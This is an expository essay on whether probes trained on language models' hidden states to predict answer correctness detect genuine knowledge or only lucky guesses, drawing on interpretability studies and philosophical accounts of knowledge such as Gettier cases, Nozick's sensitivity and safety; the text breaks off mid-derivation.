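# Does predicting correctness detect what a language model knows, or only when it guesses right?

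## What a correctness probe is and how its labels are made

A correctness probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activity to predict whether the model's answer to a question is, or will be, correct. Researchers use these probes to flag likely errors, to decide which of several models should answer a question, and to study what a model represents about its own answers. Many describe the result as finding out what the model knows, which can be misleading because a model can be right without knowing the answer.

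*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in". A language model correctly continues it with "Sweden", and may well have stored the fact in training, since plenty of text about the children's author mentions it. The same model can also answer "Sweden" correctly for an obscure Swede about whom it has stored nothing, because the name sounds Swedish and most people with such names come from Sweden. A researcher grading the two answers marks both "correct", even though the model guessed the second from the name and would have given the same answer for a Lindgren born in Minnesota.

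Language models do sometimes guess from cues such as a person's name. Saynova and colleagues fed models names from a name generator, and GPT-2 XL, an older and fairly small model, completed "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" with "Japan". They also examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that earlier work had treated as cases of recall. In 510 of them, a person's name or the wording of the prompt could have supplied the answer. Their filters detect whether such a shortcut was available, but not whether the model used it.

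### Hidden states, probes and AUROC

A language model predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one new token at a time. The model makes each prediction using dozens of layers of computation. At each layer, it computes a list of typically thousands of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. In the usual design, a token's hidden state can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones, so the hidden state at the last token of a question can reflect the whole question but none of the answer.

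A linear probe turns a hidden state into a score by weighted addition. Write h for the hidden state, w for a list of weights of the same length, and b for a single extra number. The most common kind, logistic regression, computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w·h means: multiply each number in h by its weight and add up the products. The formula squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1. A total of 0 gives p = 0.5, a total of 2 gives about 0.88, and a total of −2 about 0.12. Fitting the probe means adjusting w and b so that p comes out high for hidden states with the label "correct" and low for the rest. The penalty on each example is −log p if the label is "correct" and −log(1 − p) if it is "incorrect". The language model itself stays as it was.

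*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) finds the weights in an even simpler way. It averages the hidden states that precede right answers and subtracts the average of those that precede wrong ones. The difference is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score measures how far along it a new state lies. Researchers like such weak classifiers because if a weighted sum is enough to extract some information, the model has already computed it, but the model may not use that information when it answers.

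The standard measure of a probe's success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the probe scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so random scoring gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, and the correct answer scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks answers, so it can be high even if only half of the answers the probe rates 90% likely to be correct are correct.

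### Making the labels

In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a probe to predict how often a model answers a question correctly. They ask the model a question, such as the common name of *Sciurus carolinensis*, and collect 32 answers. A program marks an answer correct if it contains an accepted answer ("Eastern gray squirrel") anywhere, ignoring capitalization. The share of correct answers is the probe's target, so if the model is right 47% of the time, the probe should output 0.47. They also save the last layer's hidden state at the question's last token. They repeat this for between 2,048 and 8,192 questions per task, fit a logistic probe on 80% of the data, and test it on the remaining 20%.

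Studies differ in how they carry out each of these steps. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take one answer per question, generated with no randomness in the choice of words, and label it 1 or 0. They concede that a yes-or-no label from one answer ignores how much a model's answers can vary. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compares several targets for mathematics and code: the success rate over many attempts, the result of a single attempt, the majority answer among several, and whether at least one attempt succeeds. The last target is the most likely to count a lucky guess as a success, since one correct answer in five attempts is enough.

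Grading by program is quick but crude. A test that looks for the word "Sweden" would pass an answer that says it isn't Sweden. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had small models write conclusions to logical arguments. The share marked strictly correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5% when two stronger language models graded the conclusions instead of a keyword count. The keyword labels also made the small models' hidden states seem to carry a signal of correctness. Keyword overlap depends partly on how an answer looks, so the answer's appearance helps predict the label. Ten features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted the keyword labels as well as hidden states did (AUROC 0.870 against 0.856 on new data).

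Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues count "I don't know" as incorrect, which gives an admission of ignorance the same label as a confident false answer. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, leave refusals out. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also avoid multiple-choice questions so that lucky guesses do not distort the labels. Open questions make a blind guess unlikely to be right, but a model can still guess correctly from a cue such as a Swedish-sounding name.

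If a researcher samples many answers per question and splits them at random between training and testing, the same questions appear in both, and the probe can score well by memorising them. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) avoids this by scoring each answer with a probe trained without any answers to that question. Choosing the best layer on the test data would also inflate the result, so Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues reserve 10,000 questions solely for choosing the layer. Another check is to retrain the probe on shuffled labels, which should reduce its AUROC to about 0.5, the level of chance. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), it fell to about 0.51. These precautions support the claim that a probe predicts the label, but they don't establish what the label means.

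### Before the answer, after it, and on given statements

A probe's limits depend on when the researcher reads the hidden state. At the end of the question, the state is the same whatever the model goes on to write. If the model answers the same question twice, once correctly and once incorrectly, the probe gives both answers the same score, so it can at most estimate how often the model will answer correctly.

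A probe read after the model has answered can also use the answer itself. Orgad and colleagues compared token positions and found the strongest signal at what they call the exact answer tokens, which are the ones that would change whether the answer is correct if they were altered. In a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut, for example, the exact answer is "Hartford". For one 7-billion-parameter model, the AUROC rose from 0.76 at the end of the question to 0.85 at the exact answer on trivia questions, and from 0.72 to 0.92 on mathematics. Such a probe can rank different answers to the same question, so it is useful for picking the best of several attempts.

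Both differ from a probe trained on given statements, where the model only reads sentences that a person or a program has already labeled true or false. Villuri and colleagues also used this design. They gave a very small model 1,200 conclusions, half of which followed from their premises and half of which had been made invalid by a single edit, and asked whether each one followed. The model answered yes every time, yet a linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. (Without the premises a probe still reached 0.82, so a good part of the signal was the sentence's plausibility rather than its logic.) These labels don't depend on the model's answers, whereas a correctness label records whether the model got something right, which can happen by luck.

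### P(IK) and its descendants

The idea of training a classifier to predict whether a language model will answer correctly goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper from the AI company Anthropic by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues. They called the prediction P(IK), for the probability that "I know". They defined "I know" as the proposition that the model will answer the question correctly when its answers are sampled, which is a weaker claim than the name suggests because it equates knowing with being right.

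The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". They then added an output to the model that reads the final token of the question, and trained it together with the entire model. Because this training also changed the model's hidden states, the output was not a probe in the sense used here. For their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.864 on new trivia questions. With no further training, it was 0.624 on school mathematics problems and 0.606 on a story-completion task. Context also affected P(IK), the model's estimated probability that it knows the answer. When the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% if an encyclopedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded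 the question.

Later researchers still predicted in advance whether a model would answer correctly, but mostly without retraining the model. Teplica and colleagues use the name P(IK) for a logistic probe on an unaltered model. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fit their probes in under three minutes on an ordinary processor, once they had collected the hidden states of openly available models with up to 70 billion parameters. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes to send each problem to a model likely to solve it, and on one mathematics benchmark they matched their best single model at up to 70% lower cost. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) first built the best predictor they could from a model's outputs, then found that adding hidden states raised the AUROC by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple choice.

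### Four cases under two labels

The two labels cover at least four situations.

| | Label "correct" | Label "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the knowledge | Known and right: "Sweden", from a stored fact about Lindgren | Known but answered wrongly: the fact is stored, and the output fails to give it |
| The model lacks the knowledge | Lucky and right: "Sweden", from the sound of a name | Unknown and wrong: a false guess, or in some studies "I don't know" |

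Here, a lucky answer is a true answer produced in a way that could easily have given a false one, or that does not depend on the fact. The rows simplify the real cases, because a model may have stored a fact and still answer from the sound of the name. Such an answer also counts as lucky.

A model can know the answer and still be marked wrong for a trivial reason. When Villuri and colleagues let an 8-billion-parameter model answer their logic questions freely, 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither "yes" nor "no" and were counted as errors. Orgad and colleagues argue for a more interesting case, in which the model encodes the right answer but produces a wrong one. They drew 30 answers to each question and used a probe to choose among them. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points for some kinds of question on which the model showed no preference for the right answer. They may be right,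 but they rely on a probe to establish what the model knows, and it is unclear what probes detect.

A probe is trained to separate the columns of the table, regardless of the rows. Sampling many answers can help distinguish knowledge from wild guesses, since a lucky guess is unlikely to recur consistently. But some guesses are usually right. Kadavath and colleagues pass on an example from the researcher Owain Evans, in which a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about 75% of the time by picking numbers at random. Answers based on habit are even more consistent. Saynova and colleagues kept an answer about an invented person or place only if it was among the model's top three for at least five rewordings of the question, and they collected thousands of such cases. A success rate therefore shows how consistently a model gives the right answer, which it can do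 based on nothing more than a name.

### What a high score could mean

Suppose a probe reaches an AUROC of 0.85 on new questions. The field's vocabulary comes from interpreting such a result as evidence that the probe detects knowledge. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of information in a hidden state: question-side information, such as the topic, which any model could extract from the same words, and model-side information, such as whether this model's memory held the fact. If the probe detects knowledge, it must be using model-side information, and it should score known answers above lucky guesses even though both were labeled correct in training.

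The probe may instead detect how hard the question is. Most models answer easy questions correctly, so a probe could do well using only information about the question. Kadavath and colleagues noted that their classifier might be learning "how hard is this question in general?" In *Knowing Without Naming*, the failures of five other models predicted a model's failures better than a probe on that model's hidden states did.

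The last possibility is that the probe detects strength of recall. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on stored associations, not whether its output is true. Strength of recall is also a property of the model, so it is easy to mistake for knowledge. Strong recall usually accompanies correct answers, because most of what a model has learned firmly is true. But a probe that detects recall can score a false answer as high as a true one if the association behind it is strong enough.

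## What separates knowing from guessing right

People, like language models, are often right about things they do not know. Philosophers have tried for decades to say what knowledge requires beyond true belief, and most of their proposals are meant to rule out luck. Two of these, safety and sensitivity, define luck by what the believer would have thought if things had been different. They are useful for studying language models because a researcher can change a question or a fact and see whether the answer changes.

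### True, justified and still lucky

On the traditional definition, a person knows a proposition if and only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it, which means roughly that they have good enough reasons. Verhaegh (2025), in *Justified True Belief*, traces the modern search for such definitions to British debates of the 1940s and 1950s involving philosophers including Bertrand Russell, G. E. Moore and A. J. Ayer.

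*Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) uses an example to show that a belief can be justified and true without being knowledge. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Smith himself will get the job, however, and by chance he also has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true and his evidence is strong, but he does not know it, because its truth depends on the coins in his own pocket, which he never counted.

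In Gettier's other case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Smith has no idea where Brown is, but he picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own a Ford and is driving a rental car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona, so Smith's belief is true. Both cases assume that a justified belief can be false, and that a belief correctly deduced from a justified one is also justified. Someone could save the definition by rejecting the first assumption and requiring evidence that guarantees truth, but then people would know very little about ordinary facts, such as how many coins someone has or what car they own.

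The example philosophers now use most is simpler and older. OpenStax's *Knowledge*, a chapter of a free textbook, quotes Russell's 1948 version, in which a man looks at a stopped clock at a moment when it happens to be right. If the clock has always been reliable, he has good reason to trust it, and he gets the time right, but he still doesn't know what time it is. The same chapter has a much earlier case from the Indian philosopher Dharmakīrti, in which a mirage leads a traveler to believe, correctly, that there is water in a valley.

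### Nozick's tracking account

The American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 to drop justification and require that a belief "track" the truth. As *The Backward Clock, Truth-Tracking, and Safety* (2015) sets out the account, S knows that p by method M just in case:

1. p is true;
2. S believes, using M, that p;
3. if p were false and S used M, S would not believe p;
4. if p were true and S used M, S would believe p.

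The third condition is sensitivity and the fourth is adherence. Both are "if … then" statements that philosophers evaluate by considering possible worlds, not just the actual one. A possible world is a complete way that things might have been, and these worlds are ordered by how closely they resemble the actual one. Sensitivity holds if S does not believe p in the closest worlds where p is false and S uses the same method. Adherence holds if S believes p in the close worlds where p is true and S uses that method.

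Suppose you wake from a nap at 4:30, look at a working clock with no second hand, and believe it is 4:30. If it had been 4:31, you would have believed it was 4:31, so your belief is sensitive. If you had stood slightly closer to the clock at 4:30, you would still have believed it was 4:30, so your belief is also adherent. Now suppose the clock had stopped exactly 24 hours earlier. Your belief is still true and adherent, but if it had been 4:31, you would still have believed it was 4:30. Your belief is therefore insensitive, which explains why you do not know the time.

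The two cases differ in the state of the clock. Your eyes, your reasons and your state of mind could be the same in both, so someone who examined only your brain could not tell which belief was knowledge. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nozick, Robert (1938–2002)* (1998) calls Nozick's theory externalist because it replaces the believer's justification with a relation between the belief and the facts. If such a theory is right, a probe that reads only a model's hidden states cannot detect every kind of luck. It can at best detect the kinds that affect those states. Guessing from a name might be one of these, if the model computes such a guess differently from a recalled fact.

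Nozick included the reference to a method to handle the case of a grandmother who sees that her visiting grandson is well, and surely knows it. If he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her he was well, and she would believe them. Her belief therefore counts as insensitive unless we hold fixed her method, which is looking at him. If he were ill and she looked at him, she would not think he was well.

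The result of a sensitivity test can depend on where the conditional mentions the method. Zhao (2025), in *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives*, compares two versions. In the first, we check whether S still believes p in the closest world where p is false and S uses the same method. In the second, we check whether S believes p by the original method in the closest world where p is false, whatever method S uses there. Both give the right result for the grandmother. But suppose her eyesight is so bad that she cannot tell a sick person from a healthy one, so she is right only by luck. The second version still counts her belief as sensitive, because in the closest world where her grandson is ill she relies on her family. The first version does not, because it considers a world where he is ill and she still looks at him. An experimenter who changes a fact should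 therefore check that the model still uses the same method to answer, because otherwise the changed case may test a different ability.

Adherence has fewer defenders. Topey's *Saving Sensitivity* cites several arguments that adherence doesn't matter for knowledge, and most work on luck since Nozick has either used sensitivity alone or replaced sensitivity too.

### Safety

The main replacement is safety, which Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard each defend in some form. A person's belief is safe if they could not easily have been wrong, meaning that in nearly all close cases where they form a belief in the same way, that belief is true.

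Sensitivity requires that if p were false, S would not believe it. A simple form of safety requires that if S were to believe p, it would be true. The two conditions would be equivalent if they were ordinary "if … then" statements, but they are statements about what would have happened, so they are not. Sensitivity depends on what S believes in the nearest world where p is false, however remote, while safety depends on how many errors S makes in close worlds. If p is false only in remote worlds, a belief can be safe without being sensitive.

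In the stopped clock case, your belief fails both conditions. It was insensitive, and it was also unsafe, because you could easily have woken at 4:20 or 4:40, looked at the same clock and formed a false belief. The conditions give different results in a case that Sosa introduced and that Zhao gives in Pritchard's wording. Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his apartment building and a few moments later believes that it is in the basement. The chute is well maintained, has never failed, and has nothing wrong with it today, so Ernie's belief is safe. But he would have believed the same thing if the bag had snagged on the way down, so his belief is insensitive. Most people think Ernie knows where his rubbish is, so safety fits this case better than sensitivity does.

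Sensitivity and safety can also disagree about language models. If a model learned Astrid Lindgren's country of birth from biographies, its answer "Sweden" is sensitive, because had she been born in Minnesota, the biographies would have been different and so would the answer. The answer is also safe if small changes to the training text or the wording of the question would not have led the model into error. If the same model guesses "Sweden" from an obscure Swede's name, the guess is insensitive, because the model would say "Sweden" for anyone with that name. The guess is also unsafe if the surname is common in Minnesota, because the model could easily have been wrong. But if almost everyone with the name comes from Sweden, the model is in much the same position as Ernie, and a defender of safety would have to take seriously the idea that it knows.

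### Does sensitivity rule out too much?

If Ernie's case is typical, requiring sensitivity for knowledge threatens to rule out most inductive knowledge, meaning knowledge of unobserved cases based on observed ones. Some defenders of sensitivity partly accept this. Zhao reports that Kelly Becker and Sherrilyn Roush think Ernie knows only that the rubbish is very likely in the basement. Zhao finds this implausible because we ordinarily claim to know that the sun will rise tomorrow, not merely that it very likely will.

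Others argue that in the closest world where the rubbish is not in the basement, Ernie never dropped it, perhaps because a sign said that the chute was full. He would not believe in that world that the bag had arrived, so his actual belief would be sensitive after all. Zhao replies that Ernie's method includes seeing the bag go down the chute. He does not use that method in a world where he never drops the bag, and the first version of the condition excludes such worlds. The second version includes them, so Ernie's belief meets it, as it should, but so does the belief of the grandmother who can barely see. Zhao concludes that no single placement of the method in the condition handles every case.

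That is a serious problem for defining knowledge by sensitivity, but less of a problem for using sensitivity to test whether an answer depends on a fact. Ernie's belief does not respond to what happens inside the chute, whether or not he knows where the bag is, so an engineer would not rely on it to detect jams.

Sensitivity also conflicts with closure, the principle that if you know something and competently deduce something else from it, you know that too. Suppose a zoo visitor looks at a zebra and believes it is a zebra. She would not believe this if the pen held a giraffe, so her belief is sensitive. She then infers that the animal is not a disguised mule. If it were one, she would still believe it was not, so this belief is insensitive. On Nozick's account, she knows that the animal is a zebra but doesn't know that it isn't a disguised mule.

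Nozick welcomed this result because it gave him a reply to skeptics. A skeptic argues that you cannot know you are not a brain in a vat, and therefore cannot know you are reading on Earth, since reading on Earth implies not being a brain in a vat. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Nozick could accept the premise but reject the conclusion by denying closure. Many critics think this reply is unacceptable, because on his account one can also know "p and q" without knowing q.

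*Sensitivity*, a chapter of *Basic Knowledge and Conditions on Knowledge*, shows how this happens. Suppose you have a headache and, on the basis of the headache alone, you believe "I have a headache and I have all my limbs". The nearest world where this sentence is false is one where you have no headache, and there you would not believe it. The whole belief is therefore sensitive, even though your evidence has nothing to do with your limbs. The chapter fixes this by requiring sensitive belief in each part of a conjunction separately. Nozick can then keep the principle that whoever knows "p and q" can know each part, but he has to give up another attractive principle, that if you know p and know that q is equivalent to it, you are in a position to know q.

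The problem in the headache case also arises in longer answers from language models. If a model writes that an author was born in Sweden and won a certain prize, it may have learned about the prize and guessed the country. A test that changes only the prize will make the whole sentence look sensitive, so it is better to test one claim at a time.

Topey takes such failures to show that sensitivity is an imperfect sign of something more important, which is whether a belief responds to the part of the world it is about. For example, you know that you do not falsely believe you have hands. That belief is insensitive, because if you did falsely believe you had hands, you would not notice. Topey argues that it still responds to the facts through its connection with your belief that you have hands, which is sensitive. Topey suggests using sensitivity to explain when a belief is true by accident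 rather than to define knowledge, and that is enough to separate lucky answers from others.

### Necessary truths and the choice of basis

Mathematical truths could not have been false, so a belief that 12 × 13 = 156 can never be false, however someone arrived at it. If safety concerns only that one belief, it is trivially safe. On the usual logic of counterfactual conditionals, it is also trivially sensitive, because there is no possible world in which it is false. This matters in practice because researchers often study correctness probes on mathematics questions.

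Pritchard replies with the example of Mathema, whose calculator has started to produce random numbers. It displays 156 for 12 × 13, and she believes it. That belief could not have been false, but the calculator could easily have displayed another number, and she would then have formed a false belief. Pritchard therefore considers all the beliefs that someone could form on the same basis in similar circumstances, whatever their content. For a language model, this means judging its answer to 12 × 13 together with its answers to similar problems. If it gets 12 × 14 and 11 × 13 wrong, it probably got 12 × 13 right by luck or from memory of that particular product.

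*The Backward Clock, Truth-Tracking, and Safety* takes its title from a case designed to show that the basis of a belief can be difficult to identify. A cult has built a clock whose hands jump to 5:00 at four in the afternoon and then run backwards for an hour. You wake and look at it at 4:30, the only moment in that hour when it is right. Your belief is as lucky as it was with the stopped clock. But it is sensitive, because at 4:31 the hands would have pointed to 4:29 and you would have believed that instead. It is also adherent, so it counts as knowledge on Nozick's account.

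Whether the belief is safe depends on how we describe its basis. If the basis is that you looked at the clock, the belief is unsafe, since at almost any other moment you would have been wrong. If the basis is that the hands pointed to 4:30, it is safe, since within that hour they point to 4:30 only when it is 4:30. The paper argues for the second description, because just looking at a clock doesn't give anyone a reason to believe it is a particular time. A defender of Pritchard can answer that the random calculator case also needs the first, looser kind of description, because if Mathema's basis is that the display reads 156, her belief is safe too. The looser description gives the right result in both cases, but choosing it still needs a justification that doesn't appeal to those results.

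Roland and Cogburn (2024), in *Pritchard's Epistemology and Necessary Truths*, argue that Pritchard's version still fails for necessary truths, and that adding a requirement of cognitive ability does not help. They end with what they call a radical suggestion, that the problem in such cases may be whether the person has really formed the belief, rather than luck. Topey offers defenders of sensitivity a different solution. When someone wonders whether her own mathematical beliefs are true by luck, the relevant worlds may include impossible ones that she cannot rule out in advance. This makes the question meaningful again, but no one can build an impossible world for an experiment, so the practical choice with arithmetic is to vary the problem.

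A belief can also be trivially safe when the fact it concerns merely could not easily have been different. Topey points out that if p is true and S believes it in every close world, the belief is safe even if nothing connects it to the fact. A child who has learned to answer "Paris" to every question about capitals holds a safe belief about the capital of France, if we consider only that question. Considering neighboring questions reveals the problem, as it does with Mathema, so whether the belief counts as safe again depends on which neighboring cases we choose.

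### Closeness is not probability

A belief that was very unlikely to be wrong could still easily have been wrong. Suppose you hold one ticket out of ten million and believe, before you hear the result, that it has lost. The probability that you are right is 0.9999999, yet most philosophers deny that you know the ticket has lost. A world where your ticket wins is improbable, but it is close to the actual world because it differs only in which numbers came up.

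Zhao uses this to answer the objection that even a reliable chute like Ernie's can have close worlds in which a bag snags. Zhao replies that if the bag could easily have snagged, we would hesitate to say that Ernie knows, as we do with the lottery. We credit him with knowledge because we picture a chute that would jam only if it had a real defect. On this view, Ernie can know where his bag is even though a lottery player is statistically more likely to be right.

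Here is how the cases come out if we keep the method fixed when testing sensitivity:

| Belief | Sensitive? | Safe? | Common judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is 4:30", from a working clock | Yes | Yes | Knowledge |
| "It is 4:30", from a stopped clock | No | No | Luck |
| "It is 4:30", from the backward clock | Yes | Depends on the basis | Luck |
| "The rubbish is in the basement" | No | Yes | Knowledge |
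| "My ticket has lost", from the odds alone | No | No, if a win counts as close | Not knowledge |

When a researcher tests a model on 100 changed questions, the percentage it gets right depends on which changed questions the researcher chose to count as neighbors, so the percentage is not itself a measure of closeness. For the same answer, ten rewordings of the question and ten questions about similar people could give very different results, and each set would test for a different way of going wrong.

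### Competence, or truth alone

Sosa later moved from safety towards an account based on skill. His standard example is an archer. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits because of that skill. If one gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and another blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because the archer's skill does not explain why it hit. Sosa treats belief the same way and identifies a basic kind of knowledge with apt belief, meaning belief that is true because of the believer's competence. Gettier's Smith reasons competently and reaches a true belief, but his competence does not explain why it is true.

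This account and safety give different results when someone's surroundings are misleading. A driver passes through a region full of barn facades and happens to look at the only real barn. Her belief that it is a barn is unsafe, since she could easily have looked at a facade. But her good eyesight led her to the truth, and Sosa is willing to grant her knowledge of the basic kind. People's intuitions about this case vary. Pritchard requires a belief to be both safe and the product of the believer's abilities, but *The Backward Clock, Truth-Tracking, and Safety* argues that the backward clock case meets even this requirement, since you reached the right answer using your eyes and your ability to read a clock.

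A competence account fits the way researchers already think about mechanisms in language models. Retrieving a stored fact is a different ability from associating names with countries. But it is hard to show that a model was right because of a particular ability. One would have to find the internal process that produced the answer and establish what that process is good at. Checking for errors in changed cases is much easier, and it is also one of the better ways to learn what ability a model has.

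In two papers in the early 1990s, Crispin Sartwell argued that knowledge is simply true belief, with no extra ingredient. He reasoned that when people inquire into whether something is so, their goal is to believe the truth about it. Justification matters because it is a good way to reach that goal and to check whether one has reached it, but it is not part of the goal itself. To the objection that a lucky guess is not knowledge, Sartwell replied that a mere guess is usually not a belief either, since believing involves some commitment.

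The reply works for a coin toss but much less well for the man with the stopped clock. He is fully committed to its being 4:30, so Sartwell has to say that he knows the time. Even someone who agrees will want to distinguish him from a man with a working clock, because only the second man can be relied on for the time ten minutes later. That is the difference that matters to someone deciding whether to rely on a model, whatever they call knowledge. Williamson holds the opposite view, that knowing is a basic state of mind that can't be broken down into belief plus other conditions. He treats safety as a requirement for knowledge, not as part of its definition.

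### Do language models believe anything?

All these accounts assume that the knower has beliefs. Researchers on language models often assume less. In 2019, Petroni and colleagues counted a model as knowing a fact if it correctly completed a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". That is close to Sartwell's view, with a correct completion in place of a true belief. If models have no beliefs, then on every account above except perhaps the loosest, no true output of a model is knowledge, so a correctness probe cannot detect knowledge.

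Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a language model's output fits the facts only when its probabilities happen to coincide with them. They describe text generation as a random walk on a graph of tokens, where the model draws each next token according to the probabilities it has computed. Settings that make the output more or less random change how the model explores these probabilities, but they don't make it aim at being right. A larger model estimates the probabilities better, which improves fluency without giving the model any new contact with the facts. On this view a false answer is not a malfunction, since the same process produces true and false text, with "no internal symmetry break between truthful and false continuations".

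Much of this description is accurate, and it is a good reason not to infer belief from fluent, confident prose. But the word "happen" overstates the role of chance. The probabilities come from text, and people wrote much of that text because they knew something. A model assigns a high probability to "Sweden" after a question about Lindgren's birthplace partly because she was born there and many people recorded it. If the facts had been different, the text and the probabilities would have been different too. Nozick required this kind of dependence for knowledge. A shared process does not rule out knowledge either. The man with the stopped clock and the man with the working one use the same eyes and the same habits of inference, but only the second knows the time.

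Researchers can also measure whether a model's internal states differ between true and false answers. The probes of Orgad and colleagues separated right answers from wrong ones well above chance, so the hidden states differ statistically. That result does not refute Quattrociocchi and colleagues, because the difference could reflect how hard the questions are rather than anything like a regard for truth. But it does mean that describing generation as a random walk cannot settle the matter by itself, because the rules for choosing the next step can be very simple or very elaborate, and the dispute is about those rules.

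Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look at the rules. They collect five conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representation and argue that language models meet all of them:

- their internal states carry information about the world;
- those states cause the outputs;
- the states take part in something like ordinary reasoning;
- relations among the states mirror relations among the things they represent;
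- a process of selection produced them, with training in the role of evolution.

Their main illustration is Othello-GPT, a language model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without a description of the board or the rules. Probes on its hidden states identified whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. The probe might have learned the rules itself and worked out the board from a record of the moves, so the researchers altered the hidden states to represent a different board. The model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered position, which showed that the model was using the information the probe had found.

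This is an effective reply to the claim that a system trained to predict text can represent only text, because representing the board is a good way to predict the next move. Goldstein and Levinstein answer the claim that models merely memorize by citing a model trained on clock arithmetic, which first memorized its examples and later switched to a general procedure that adds numbers by placing them on a circle. They also answer the claim that words mean nothing to a system without senses. They argue that a causal chain runs from cats to text about cats to the model, and that a barometer represents a coming storm without being caused by one.

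Goldstein and Levinstein also report contrary evidence. Other researchers found that Othello-GPT's moves may come from thousands of small rules, and models that learn "A is B" often fail to conclude that "B is A". More importantly, Goldstein and Levinstein don't claim to have shown that models have beliefs. On most theories, a belief involves both a representation and a disposition to act on it, and the two find the evidence about models' dispositions suggestive but inconclusive. A board position is also an easy case because the game fixes it completely, whereas a model's training text contains rumors, fiction and mistakes about nearly everything else.

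Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, takes a middle position and argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge, in the sense that the philosopher Martin Davies developed to explain how people can follow rules of grammar they cannot state. In Davies's account, someone tacitly knows a rule if a pattern in their behavior has a common internal cause that corresponds to the rule. On this view, a model could tacitly know something without holding anything like a considered opinion about it. Its outputs alone would not show that it had this knowledge, since a list of memorized cases could produce the same pattern.

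### "Belief" and "method" in tests of a model

One can test a model for lucky answers without settling whether it has a mind, as long as the two central terms are clearly defined. Here, a model "believes" an answer if it gives that answer most of the time when asked the question repeatedly and in different ordinary wordings, without instructions to pretend or play a role. This definition excludes one-off guesses, much as Sartwell does, but includes stable habits such as answering "Sweden" for every Swedish-sounding name. It also allows for latent knowledge, which a model represents but does not express in its answers. Detecting latent knowledge requires evidence from inside the model in addition to its answers.

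"Method" is harder to define, because the verdict depends on the definition. For facts that a model has learned, the method has to include the training that stored them. If it were only the finished model, every answer from memory would be insensitive. The model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) determine how it answers, and they stay the same whatever we imagine about Lindgren's birth, so it would go on answering "Sweden". The same would be true of people if we froze their memories before changing the past. A test of sensitivity therefore has to change what the model learned or find a substitute for doing so. If the fact is in the prompt, the method is reading the prompt, and the researcher only needs to change the text.

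Tests of safety naturally start with a broad description of the method, in which the same model answers the same kind of question with the same kind of instructions and the same settings for choosing words. A narrower description also specifies how the model reached the answer, such as by recalling a stored fact or guessing from a name. The broad description is easy to apply, but it can lead us to count errors against an answer that the model reached in a different way. Suppose a model recalls Lindgren's birthplace when the question gives her full name, but guesses when it gives only her surname. A wrong guess from the surname is not evidence against the recalled answer.

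## How lucky answers affect what a probe learns

Correctness labels count a lucky guess as a success, so a probe trained on them is trained to predict both knowledge and lucky guesses. This does little harm if nothing in the hidden state indicates which guesses will succeed. If the hidden state does contain such information, the probe can score well without detecting knowledge.

### What an ideal probe outputs

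Suppose a model gives 100 answers from nearly identical hidden states and gets 70 of them right. If a logistic probe outputs p for all of them, its average penalty is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7. A probe with enough data that wasn't limited to weighted sums would therefore learn to output P(correct | h), the probability that an answer is correct given the hidden state h, though real probes only approximate this.

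Now divide the model's answers into those it gives from knowledge and those it guesses. A guess here is any answer that does not come from knowledge, including a confident one based on the sound of a name. Write

- k(h) for the probability that the model knows the answer, given h;
- s for the slip rate, the probability that the grader marks a known answer wrong;
- g(h) for the probability that the grader marks a guess right, given h.

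A correct answer is either a known answer without a slip or a successful guess, so

P(correct | h) = k(h)(1 − s) + (1 − k(h)) g(h) = g(h) + k(h)(1 − s − g(h))

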